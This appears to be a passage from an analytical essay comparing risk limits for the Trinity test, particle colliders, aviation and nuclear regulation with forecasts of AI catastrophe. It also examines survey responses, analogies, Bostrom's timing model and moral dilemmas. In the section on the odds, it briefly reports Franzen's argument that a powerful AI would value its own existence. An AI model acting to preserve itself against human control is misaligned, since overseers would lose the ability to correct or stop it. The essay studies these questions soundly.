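Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, rejected the story. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, revived Buck's figure in 1975 in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Bethe answered that there had never been any such probability and that ignition was "simply impossible". He later told the journalist John Horgan that Compton had seen neither Bethe's calculations nor the much better ones by the physicist Emil Konopinski, according to SlashFilm's *Were Oppenheimer's Chances Of Igniting The Atmosphere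 Real?*.

The physics supports Bethe. The fire could spread only if fusing nitrogen nuclei released energy faster than the hot air lost it as X-rays. Physics Today's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* reproduces a secret 1946 report's graph of the two rates across a range of temperatures. The report concluded that a self-sustaining reaction was unlikely at any temperature.

The number has also changed in retelling. In Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, an addendum to Horgan's interview gives Compton's figure as one in three million, which is one-ninth of three in one million. Nautilus keeps Buck's figure but says only that the scientists' estimate "allegedly" met the limit.

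Bethe and Compton may have been talking about different things. Someone can accept a calculation showing that a reaction is impossible and still allow a small chance that the calculation contains an error. Compton could reasonably have set a limit on that chance, but there is no good evidence that anyone calculated it to be just under three in a million.

Whether the limit was strict depends on how much future lives count. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone meant about 7,000 expected deaths, few compared with the toll of the war. If Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives count too, the expected loss is 30 billion lives. Someone who agrees with Parfit should therefore demand a far lower limit than someone who counts only the living.

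Physicists had a similar argument in 1999 about whether a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might create a form of matter that would destroy the earth. AI Impacts describes two reports that used evidence from nature, such as the moon's survival under constant bombardment by cosmic rays, to put an upper bound on the chance. One report, published by the European laboratory CERN, put the bound at two in a hundred million and called it "safe and stringent". The team behind the other report first described their bounds as comfortable, then withdrew the remark and declined to say what chance would be acceptable.

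The physicist Adrian Kent objected that, with about 6 billion people alive, the CERN bound allowed for 120 expected deaths. Nobody would permit an experiment that was certain to kill 120 members of the public. He proposed a limit of one in 10¹⁵ a year, or one in 10²² if future lives count. The CERN bound is the largest chance that the evidence from nature could not exclude, but Kent's comparison treats it as an estimate. The physicists thought on theoretical grounds that the true chance was far smaller. Kent's stronger argument was that people with no stake in an experiment should help to agree on a limit well in advance, because otherwise scientists can calculate the risk first and then call whatever number they get acceptable.

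People sometimes have to judge a risk that no one has calculated. In 1974, a committee of American biologists asked colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the results might escape and cause disease. Its chairman, Paul Berg, said much later that the members had believed there was little or no risk, but "nobody could say zero risk". Biologists observed the pause, and a conference in 1975 let most of the work resume under strict rules. As AI Impacts notes, AI researchers have no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction either.

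### What regulators allow

Regulators set numerical limits for much smaller disasters. The most famous is aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, applies this limit separately to each "catastrophic failure condition", meaning a failure, such as the loss of all flight controls, that would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft. People often misread the limit as one crash of any kind per billion flight hours.

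The number goes back to the supersonic airliner Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They wanted Concorde to do better than that tenth, or one in 10 million. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them:

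1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

The FAA says the figure is not a target for the accident rate. A design that meets it can still break the rules, because they also forbid any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a policy that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to the average nearby resident's risk of dying suddenly in an accident, as its *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* explains. If other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, the limit is one in 2 million. The policy also proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once per million years of reactor operation.

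Extra caution about large disasters isn't confined to the public. In 1980, the regulator's own advisers proposed giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. They suggested raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so that one accident that kills 100 people would count for about as much as 250 separate deaths. The final policy didn't include this weighting.

American rules for rocket launches cap the expected number of public casualties at one in 10,000 per launch and any one person's chance of becoming a casualty at one in a million, according to eCFR's *Safety criteria*.

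People who argue about AI sometimes compare risk limits set per hour with a forecast of, say, a 2% chance of catastrophe this century. A limit per hour looks tiny because an hour is short, so the comparison means little until both figures cover the same period and the same amount of activity.

| Limit | Amount of activity, as an example | What the limit would allow in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion per flight hour, for one catastrophic failure condition | A fleet that flies 10 million hours a year | 1 such failure expected |
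| 1 in a million per reactor-year, for a large release | 100 reactors | About a 1% chance of a release |
| 1 in 10,000 expected casualties per launch | 100 launches a year | 1 casualty expected |

In the other direction, a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe spread evenly over 75 years converts to about one in 33 million per hour. That is about 30 times the aviation limit for one failure condition, even though it sounds reassuring.

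Two risks stated over the same period can still differ in how many people they would harm. A 1% chance per century of a large nuclear release looks close to a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe, but the release would endanger a region while the AI catastrophe might kill billions. Risks to individuals and to society also need separate limits, because one person's chance of death can be the same whether an accident would kill them alone or a million people with them, while society's expected losses would differ.

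### The airline comparison in Australia

In the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), 933 Australians answered questions about safety standards and explicit trade-offs. Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026) that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, while expert forecasts implied that it was at least 4,000 times riskier. He compares that risk to five Dreamliner airliners crashing every day.

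The article doesn't show how he arrived at 4,000, but judging by its other figures, he seems to be comparing expected deaths per year. Commercial flights kill about 150 people a year, and 4,000 times that is 600,000. Five crashes a day, with about 330 people on each aircraft, would also kill about 600,000 people a year.

Noetel says that expert forecasters put the chance of catastrophe from AI by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. These figures match a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, held in 2022. There, a catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasters with strong records gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing one by 2100, including a 0.38% chance of causing extinction. Suppose that any catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly a tenth of 8 billion people. The expected deaths are then

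(0.38% × 8 billion) + (1.75% × 800 million) = 44.4 million.

Over 75 years, that is about 592,000 deaths a year, or 3,950 times the toll from flying. The tournament's AI specialists gave chances of 12% and 3%, which give a multiple of about 28,000. Noetel gives 30,000 for AI experts, so his article probably used a similar calculation.

The arithmetic is sound on those assumptions, but other reasonable choices change the answer enormously.

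| What the comparison uses | AI is riskier by a factor of about |
|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year, if there is a 2% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity | 1,400 |
| Expected deaths a year, using the tournament's chances of catastrophe and extinction | 4,000 |
| Expected deaths a year, if there is a 2% chance that AI kills everyone | 14,000 |
| A 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100, against the 1-in-30-million chance of dying on one flight | 600,000 |

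The last row compares 75 years with one flight, a mistake that conversion prevents. In the other three rows, these forecasts imply a much greater danger than flying, but the results differ by a factor of ten depending on what "catastrophe" means.

Using another panel's estimates would change the result again. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study, partly by University of Queensland researchers, in which experts judged 18 AI risks to each have a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. If catastrophic harm meant the death of a tenth of humanity, any one of these risks would be more than 100,000 times as dangerous as flying. The experts probably had a lower threshold in mind.

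The image of five crashes a day also suggests deaths that are happening now. The 600,000 is an average over the rest of the century, and nearly all of it comes from futures the forecasters thought unlikely. In the future they thought most likely, AI causes no such catastrophe.

What the 94% wanted is also uncertain. Someone who expects AI to meet aviation's safety standards may be thinking of inspections, licences and crash investigations. Few people know how many air passengers die each year, so the responses are weak evidence that respondents would accept up to 150 deaths a year from AI but no more.

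### Delays and one-per-cent chances

The survey's trade-off questions are more informative because they include numbers. Noetel reports that 80% of participants would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and extending lives by 20 years.

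His article doesn't give the full wording of these questions or the definition of catastrophe that participants read. The definition matters because reducing the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5% saves 36 million expected lives if a catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity, and 360 million if it kills everyone.

Supporting a delay involves a trade-off only for people who think they would lose something by waiting. Many participants may not have thought so, since 72% wanted the government to put managing AI's risks ahead of driving innovation. For someone who expects AI mainly to take jobs and spread false information, ten years without it is another benefit of the delay. Mentioning a specific loss in the question, such as ten more years without a treatment for dementia, would make it a harder test of support for a delay.

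Participants may also have replaced the 5% with their own estimate. *Australians are concerned about AI risks* reports that in an earlier round of the survey, about one in three Australians thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years. People who believe this may support a delay regardless of the percentage in the question.

The question about a 1% risk offered a large benefit, and the public divided evenly on whether to accept it. Anyone who counted only their own expected years of life would accept, even if the catastrophe killed everyone. Those who refused may care about other people or future generations, or may doubt that AI would deliver the benefits. Some may object to anyone gambling with all of humanity, as others object to selling organs.

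Some experts would accept such odds. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has written that his own limit for the risk of extinction "might be as high as" 2% if AI would answer humanity's greatest questions. AI Impacts calculates that a 2% risk amounts to about 160 million expected deaths, not counting future lives. Aaronson's limit is more than 6,000 times the one Buck attributed to Compton, even though Compton believed that stopping might let the Nazis win the war.

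A single question about a 1% risk cannot show whether the people who refused would accept a smaller risk or would refuse any risk. Researchers could find out by offering the same benefits at a risk of one in 10,000 and then one in a million. If most of those who refused then accepted, this would show that the size of the risk matters to them and that better safety could change their minds. If they still refused at one in a million, the cause could be probability neglect or a principled objection to the gamble, and the researchers would have to ask them why.

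## Analogies and thought experiments in the public argument over AI

The Australian survey described its gamble with a percentage and a list of benefits. In public debate, people more often compare advanced AI to a gamble listeners already have feelings about, such as Russian roulette or dangerous surgery. Most of these comparisons concern superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

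Whoever picks an analogy for AI also decides four things that affect whether a gamble seems acceptable: whether the people at risk have consented, what they could gain, what happens if they decline, and whether they will face the same risk again.

| Case | Do the people at risk consent? | What could they gain? | What if they decline? | How often? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian roulette with everyone's lives | No | Nothing | They live on safely | Usually repeated |
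| "Gambling with our lives" | No | Little, since the gambler keeps the winnings | They keep what they have | Unclear |
| Boarding an untested plane | Yes, each passenger | A journey | They take another plane or stay at home | Once |
| A world vote on superintelligence | A majority does | Very long life and great wealth | Life goes on as it is now | Once |
| Surgery for a fatal illness | Yes, the patient | Many more years of life | They die fairly soon | Once |

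The development of AI doesn't fit any row exactly, so each side can find real faults in the other's comparison.

### Roulette and gambling

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared AI development to Russian roulette at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that governments neglect their duty if they let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". In the actual game, a player fires a revolver at his own head with one of its six chambers loaded, so his chance of dying is one in six, or about 17%. Russell's complaint is mainly about consent and authority, so it would still apply if the risk were one in a hundred.

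Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, made a much stronger claim about the odds in a 2023 essay for Nautilus. They wrote that even the safest AI they could hope for would amount to Russian roulette "with a live round in almost every chamber". Five rounds in six chambers would mean an 83% chance of death. They argue that people could never control a superintelligent AI, because they could not explain or predict its choices and therefore could not verify that it was safe. This argument supports their demand that companies prove their products safe before releasing them. It gives weaker support to their claim about the odds, because someone who can't predict what a machine will do also can't predict that it will kill everyone.

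Hunt and Yampolskiy add that there is "no hurry" to develop superintelligence. The roulette comparison depends on this claim, because a player who puts the gun down loses nothing.

The Russian roulette analogy also suggests that the risk is repeated. Someone who spins the cylinder and fires four times has only a 48% chance of surviving. If companies take a new risk with every powerful model, small chances build up in the same way, and a 1% risk per model gives a 50% chance of disaster by the 69th. But that calculation assumes that the risks are independent and that nobody learns anything from earlier models.

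On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he was resigning. He wrote on X that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Both companies were then preparing to sell shares to the public. The gambling analogy suggests that the companies will keep the winnings while everyone else bears the losses, but it leaves out the people who would benefit if AI cured their diseases.

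The phrase also gives no odds. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if governments did not regulate AI and companies did not agree to slow down. The three figures cover different periods and conditions, so they aren't estimates of the same gamble.

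In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) disputes the odds of catastrophe rather than the comparison. He argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value its existence, and that people could use other AIs to defend themselves. He worries more about people using AI to harm each other. He also mentions a poll by Blue Rose Research, a firm aligned with the Democratic Party, in which 64% of about 2,300 respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. The poll is dated 9 September, the day after Coxon's posts, so it can't measure how much they changed people's minds.

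### An untested plane and a world vote

Russell has also compared AI to a plane. Fortune (2023) reports that he asked an audience in September 2023 whether they would like to board one that nobody had tested, and told them that even sandwiches were more regulated than AI. In a common variant, half of the plane's engineers say it has a 10% chance of crashing.

Almost nobody would board such a plane, partly because they could take another one or stay at home. If a flood were about to destroy the city and no other plane could leave, many of the same people would get on. Russell's own question is about the lack of testing. It is a good argument for testing a plane before selling tickets, but has little bearing on whether people should ever fly. Passengers also choose to board, whereas nobody can opt out of the risk when a company launches a superintelligence.

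In another thought experiment, the whole world votes on whether experts should build superintelligence. The experts are confident that they can build it and that they know the odds. There is a 90% chance of utopia, in which medicine can cure every disease, people live as long as they want and everyone is richer than the richest person alive today. There is a 10% chance that every human dies. The experts will go ahead only if a majority votes yes.

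With 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, about as many as ordinary causes produce over 13 years. A voter who cared only about her own expected lifespan would still vote yes, since she would have a 90% chance of living as long as she liked.

Odds of 10% for extinction and 90% for utopia are only partly realistic. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, so the 10% has some basis in what experts believe. But the 90% does not follow from such an estimate, because many outcomes lie between extinction and utopia.

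The vote also offers no third option, such as waiting ten years for better odds, so someone who would rather wait has to vote no. A majority vote does not provide the kind of consent a patient gives a surgeon, either. If everyone voted and 51% said yes, almost 4 billion people would face a risk they had rejected.

### Surgery for a fatal illness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make human extinction a subject of academic study, but he rejects the roulette comparison. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient, but without it he will probably die within months. Bostrom argues that a world without superintelligence is also unsafe, because about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes.

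His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when

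(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so x must be below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to 33%.

The 97% figure depends on counting a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom also considers people who value each later year 3% less than the one before. This has the same effect as adding 3 percentage points to the yearly risk of death. Forty years then count as 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or about 18, and 1,400 years count as 1/(0.0007 + 0.03), or about 33. The highest acceptable risk falls to about 44%.

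A patient can also wait for a better surgeon, so Bostrom's next model allows safety research to reduce the risk over time. If the launch is delayed a year, the average person has a 2.5% chance of dying of something else first. This matters only if the launch would have succeeded, so when the risk of failure is 20%, the loss from waiting is about 2 percentage points. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the gain from the first year of waiting is also about 2 points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the best delay is only eight months. With a starting risk of 50%, the first year's gain is about 5 points and the loss is little more than 1, so the best delay is more than nine years.

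Later versions of the model allow for faster safety research once researchers have a superintelligent system to study. They often favour rapid development followed by a pause of months or a few years before full use, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He also treats the launch as a single event, though he accepts that it might be gradual.

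### Why people refuse odds that the formula accepts

In the Australian survey, half of the participants would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Under Bostrom's formula, a risk of up to 33% would be acceptable for those 20 years alone. Even if the catastrophe killed everyone, accepting the 1% risk would raise the average person's expected remaining life from 40 years to 59.4 (0.99 × 60).

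People might refuse out of ordinary caution. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately, even if the prize included an extra year of life or $10,000. They should take that bet according to the formula.

A refusal at 1% is more likely to come from concern for other people or doubt about the benefits, neither of which the formula includes, than from caution. To refuse out of caution, a person would have to value 20 extra years only about a hundredth as much as the 40 she already expects. Few people can value extra years so little, since patients regularly accept operations with risks of about this size.

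The formula also implies that old and sick people should favour an earlier launch, because they have less time to wait. Nobody seems to have tested whether they do. In the German survey of 71 possible uses and effects of AI, older people saw more risk than younger people, which gives some reason to doubt that old people favour an earlier launch. Bostrom notes that people's stated preferences need not match their narrow self-interest, because an old person may care more about a grandchild than about living longer.

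### The cost of a ten-year delay

Most of the Australians said they would support a ten-year delay to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the delay avoids 4.5% of that number, or 360 million expected deaths. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people will die of ordinary causes during those ten years. The delay increases expected deaths overall only if AI would have prevented more than 58% of these ordinary deaths.

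| Ordinary deaths that AI would have prevented | Cost of waiting | Overall effect of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 620 million deaths | 260 million more deaths |
| 58% | 360 million deaths | No difference |
| None for five years, then half | 155 million deaths | 205 million fewer deaths |
| None | No deaths | 360 million fewer deaths |

The first row would require AI to end almost all death from the first day. Bostrom himself expects AI that falls just short of superintelligence to reduce death rates slowly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then take time to reach everyone. Even a superintelligence might face some of these delays, so the third row is more believable than the first.

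If a catastrophe kills only a tenth of humanity, AI would have to prevent just 6% of ordinary deaths for the delay to result in more deaths overall.

Counting deaths also ignores how long people would otherwise have lived. Extinction would kill people with an average of 40 years left, so 360 million expected deaths amount to 14.4 billion lost years. If AI prevented all 620 million ordinary deaths and gave each person 20 more years, it would add 12.4 billion years, so the delay would still save slightly more years than it lost. If AI gave each person 1,400 more years, the delay would lose far more years than it saved.

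Neither count includes people who never get to be born. With Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, a 4.5-point reduction in extinction risk saves 450 trillion expected lives, and ordinary deaths could not outweigh that. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom showed that if future lives count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. His 2026 paper deliberately considers only people who already exist.

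The arithmetic also leaves out consent. Most people have not agreed to a 5% risk of extinction, but a woman dying of cancer has not agreed to wait ten years for a cure either. Her objection to the delay is weaker if AI would not have cured her, and nobody knows whether it would have.

The calculation also depends on the delay reducing the risk as promised. Bostrom lists several ways a pause could backfire. For example, development might move to less cooperative countries, or a temporary ban might become permanent.

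### Replies to Bostrom

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". Häggström thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the support of a solid majority of the world's population, though he doesn't require everyone to agree, since that would amount to a ban. He also expects that most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, and would reject even a 1% risk. The Australian answers suggest he is about half right, though the reward in that survey was much smaller.

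Other critics replied on the online forum LessWrong, where Bostrom had posted a version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, argued that the paper leaves the patient's preferences out of the decision about surgery. People want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and a count of life-years doesn't include those wishes. Bostrom answered that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that an analysis of the trade-offs could help him make it. That answer works for a single patient, but one decision about superintelligence would apply to 8 billion people, who would not all make the same choice.

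Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on people alive today than on future generations, so a focus on existing people describes real policy better than equal concern for everyone who might ever live. Habryka accepted that people care less about future generations, but said this is very different from not caring at all.

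Another reader calculated how a little concern for future generations would change the best time to launch. In the example with a 20% starting risk and steady safety research, the purely self-interested choice is to wait eight months, which gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If people would give up a tenth of that for future generations, they could wait 11 years and still expect 1,008 years of life. The risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%. The short delays in Bostrom's simpler models therefore depend heavily on giving future people no weight.

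The same reader also found a disturbing implication in a footnote where Bostrom says that the risk can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the simplest model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, with the survivors living for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second plan monstrous, and the first is arguably worse because it would probably leave nobody to continue the human race. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that his later models include some of what it leaves out. His description of the simple model is fair, but it also means that nobody should cite the 97% as a risk worth taking.

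### The red and blue buttons

In April 2026, a thought experiment spread online. Everyone in the world must privately press a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone survives. If fewer than half do, only those who pressed red survive.

| | Most people press blue | Most people press red |
|---|---|---|
| You press blue | Everyone survives | You die, along with everyone else who pressed blue |
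| You press red | Everyone survives | You survive, but everyone who pressed blue dies |

Know Your Meme's *Red Button or Blue Button Question* traces the puzzle to an April 2023 Reddit poll. The puzzle became famous after the writer Tim Urban posted it on X on 24 April 2026. His post had more than 22 million views within three days, and 57.9% of about 95,500 voters chose blue.

Red is the safer choice for anyone who cares only about surviving, because people who press it live whatever others choose. If everyone pressed red, nobody would die. Open Forum's *Them or us?* (2026) explains that this outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. But some people will certainly press blue, and they will die unless enough others press blue too.

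*Pressing the Button* (Kreuder, 2026) considers whether morality requires people to take the risk of pressing blue. One argument for red is that a single vote among 8 billion will almost certainly change nothing, so pressing blue is reckless. The reply is that billions of lives depend on the result, which may make up for the tiny chance of casting the deciding vote.

A rough calculation shows when pressing blue is worth the risk. Suppose you think that between 40% and 70% of people will press blue, with every result equally likely. There are about 2.4 billion possible totals, so your chance of casting the deciding vote is one in 2.4 billion. If you do, you save about 4 billion people. Pressing blue therefore saves an average of 4/2.4, or about 1.7, lives. Your own chance of dying is one in three, because a third of the range lies below 50%. Someone who values a stranger's life as much as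 her own should press blue. But if you are sure that at most 40% will press blue, doing so would kill you without saving anyone. Population size has little effect on the answer, because a larger population makes a deciding vote less likely but increases the number of people it would save.

The colours themselves might have influenced some of the choices, since Americans associate blue with the Democratic Party and red with the Republicans. YouGov's *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026) tested this in early May with 1,112 American adults. A randomly chosen half got the original question, and the rest got a version with yellow instead of blue and purple instead of red.

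| Group | Chose blue | Chose yellow |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 64% | 62% |
| Democrats | 75% | 73% |
| Independents | 66% | 52% |
| Republicans | 49% | 63% |

The colours made almost no difference overall. Republicans were 14 points more willing to choose the cooperative button when it was yellow, as expected if some avoided blue for political reasons. However, only 155 Republicans answered the first version and 164 the second. After allowing for YouGov's weighting, the gap is about two standard errors, which is borderline evidence even for a single planned comparison. Independents moved just as far in the opposite direction, for which party colours give no obvious reason, so both shifts may be largely chance.

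YouGov's poll also suggested that people are more cooperative than Urban's did. In the YouGov sample, 17% of those who got the original question were unsure. Among those who picked a button, 77% chose blue, compared with 58% in Urban's poll on X. Neither poll put anyone's life at risk, and some people who chose blue might press red if the buttons were real.

Superintelligence resembles the puzzle in that a few people's choices could kill others. But people worried about AI have no red button that guarantees their own survival. The puzzle also offers no benefit for taking the risk. A person could press blue out of concern for others and oppose superintelligence for the same reason.

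### An audience before and after a talk

Few studies have measured whether the public case for AI extinction risk changes people's minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. The speaker, Nate Soares, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then spent another 35 discussing objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, before taking questions.

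About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

That rise overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved only from the 40–60% range to the next one up. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one the second time, and 6 gave a lower one.

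The starting point was high because people who spend an evening on a book with that title are likely to be worried about AI already. In a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers a similar question, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, the median answer was 5%. Before the talk, 93% of the Harvard audience also agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

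This self-selection makes the size of the change a poor guide to how other audiences would react, though it doesn't explain why the same people gave higher estimates afterwards. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because the talk had not convinced them, the results overstate its effect. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, even though the survey was anonymous. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group. Because they did not survey people again later, they can't say whether the change lasted. They tested the event as a whole, so the results don't show whether any particular argument or analogy persuaded people.

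The change was largest among people who knew little about the subject. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it before, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered them.

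## Can dilemma answers explain public attitudes to AI risk?

Half of the Australians in the SARA survey refused a 1% chance of catastrophe, and most of the Americans in YouGov's poll chose the blue button. It is tempting to use answers like these to explain what the public thinks about AI. A woman who won't push one man off a bridge to save five may seem likely to oppose AI as well, because she won't let a company endanger some people in order to help others. This explanation depends on four premises:

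1. Her answer to the dilemma reflects a stable judgment.
2. The dilemma shares the morally important features of AI risk.
3. She accepts the probabilities and options that the dilemma states.
4. The judgment behind her answer also influences her attitude to AI policy.

The link between people's judgments about dilemmas and their views on AI policy is the hardest of these to establish. It could exist even if trolley cases were nothing like AI, since a general reluctance to harm people might lead someone both to refuse to push a person in front of a trolley and to oppose AI. But researchers would then need data to find the link, because they couldn't infer it from any similarity between the cases.

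### Do people give the same answer twice?

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, the same six sacrificial dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the agent should cause one person's death to save five others. The characters had different names the second time, to make the stories harder to recognise.

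The correlation between the first and second ratings averaged 0.66. About half of the ratings changed, by two points on average, and 14% crossed the midpoint. These reversals were least common in the transplant case (8%) and the footbridge case (10%), and most common in the "Gas" case (20%). Some of the changes may have been sensible, since a week is long enough to think again or discuss the case with a friend.

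Dilemma answers are about as stable as psychologists' other measures of moral judgment, though none is very stable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared their result with earlier tests of moral reasoning, whose correlations over time ranged from 0.44 to 0.72.

Reversals matter less when measuring a whole population. If 7 people in 100 switch from approving to disapproving and another 7 switch the other way, the share who approve stays the same even though 14 people changed their minds. Dilemma answers are therefore more reliable evidence of how many people would accept a sacrifice than of why one person worries about AI and another doesn't.

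Unstable answers can also hide a real connection. The correlation that a researcher observes is roughly the true correlation multiplied by √(r₁ × r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning how closely each agrees with itself when people answer again. Suppose that the true correlation between a moral judgment and an attitude to AI is 0.5, and that both measures have a reliability of 0.66. The researcher will then observe a correlation of only

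0.5 × √(0.66 × 0.66) = 0.33.

The judgment will seem to account for 11% of the variance in attitudes when it really accounts for 25%. Averaging each person's answers to several dilemmas reduces this underestimate.

### How a trolley case differs from AI development

| Feature | Trolley case with a switch | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Every outcome is certain | Experts disagree about the outcomes and how likely they are |
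| Victims | One known person dies and five others live | Nobody knows who would be harmed, and the same people might gain or lose |
| Who decides | One bystander | Many companies and governments, which react to each other |
| Time | Seconds | Years, with new decisions for each model |
| Reversibility | Nobody can undo a death | Companies can withdraw a model, but nobody could undo extinction |
| Consent | Nobody asks the person on the side track | Nobody has asked most of the world, though voters can influence their governments |
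| Slowing down | Impossible | Possible if enough developers take part, but it would delay the benefits |

Estimates of the risk vary widely. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe at 99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI accounting for about 3 of those 5 percentage points.

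The difference in victims may matter even more. The man on the side track gains nothing when the five survive, so diverting the trolley sacrifices him for other people. A catastrophe caused by AI could kill almost anyone, including people whose illnesses AI might otherwise have cured. Someone could refuse to ever sacrifice one person for five and still accept a gamble in which everyone, including her, might gain or lose. People's answers to the trolley dilemma seem more relevant to harms that fall on one group while another benefits, as when a company replaces its staff with AI.

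It is also unclear which AI policy corresponds to pushing the man off the footbridge. A company building a dangerous system and a government banning it are both acting, and development will continue unless someone intervenes. Someone who mainly objects to causing harm might oppose the development, while someone who mainly prefers not to intervene might oppose the ban. Both would refuse to push the man, so people who give the same answer to the dilemma can hold opposite views on AI.

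No one decides about AI alone, either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that halting the race would require coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. The debate that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 showed how difficult this would be. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) describes how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed deliberately pacing the most advanced AI. Donald Trump rejected new restrictions because he thought they would help China, and Chinese officials called Amodei's proposal an American attempt to hold their country back. Questions about a lone bystander can't show whether a person who wants the whole world to slow down would also want her own country to slow down alone.

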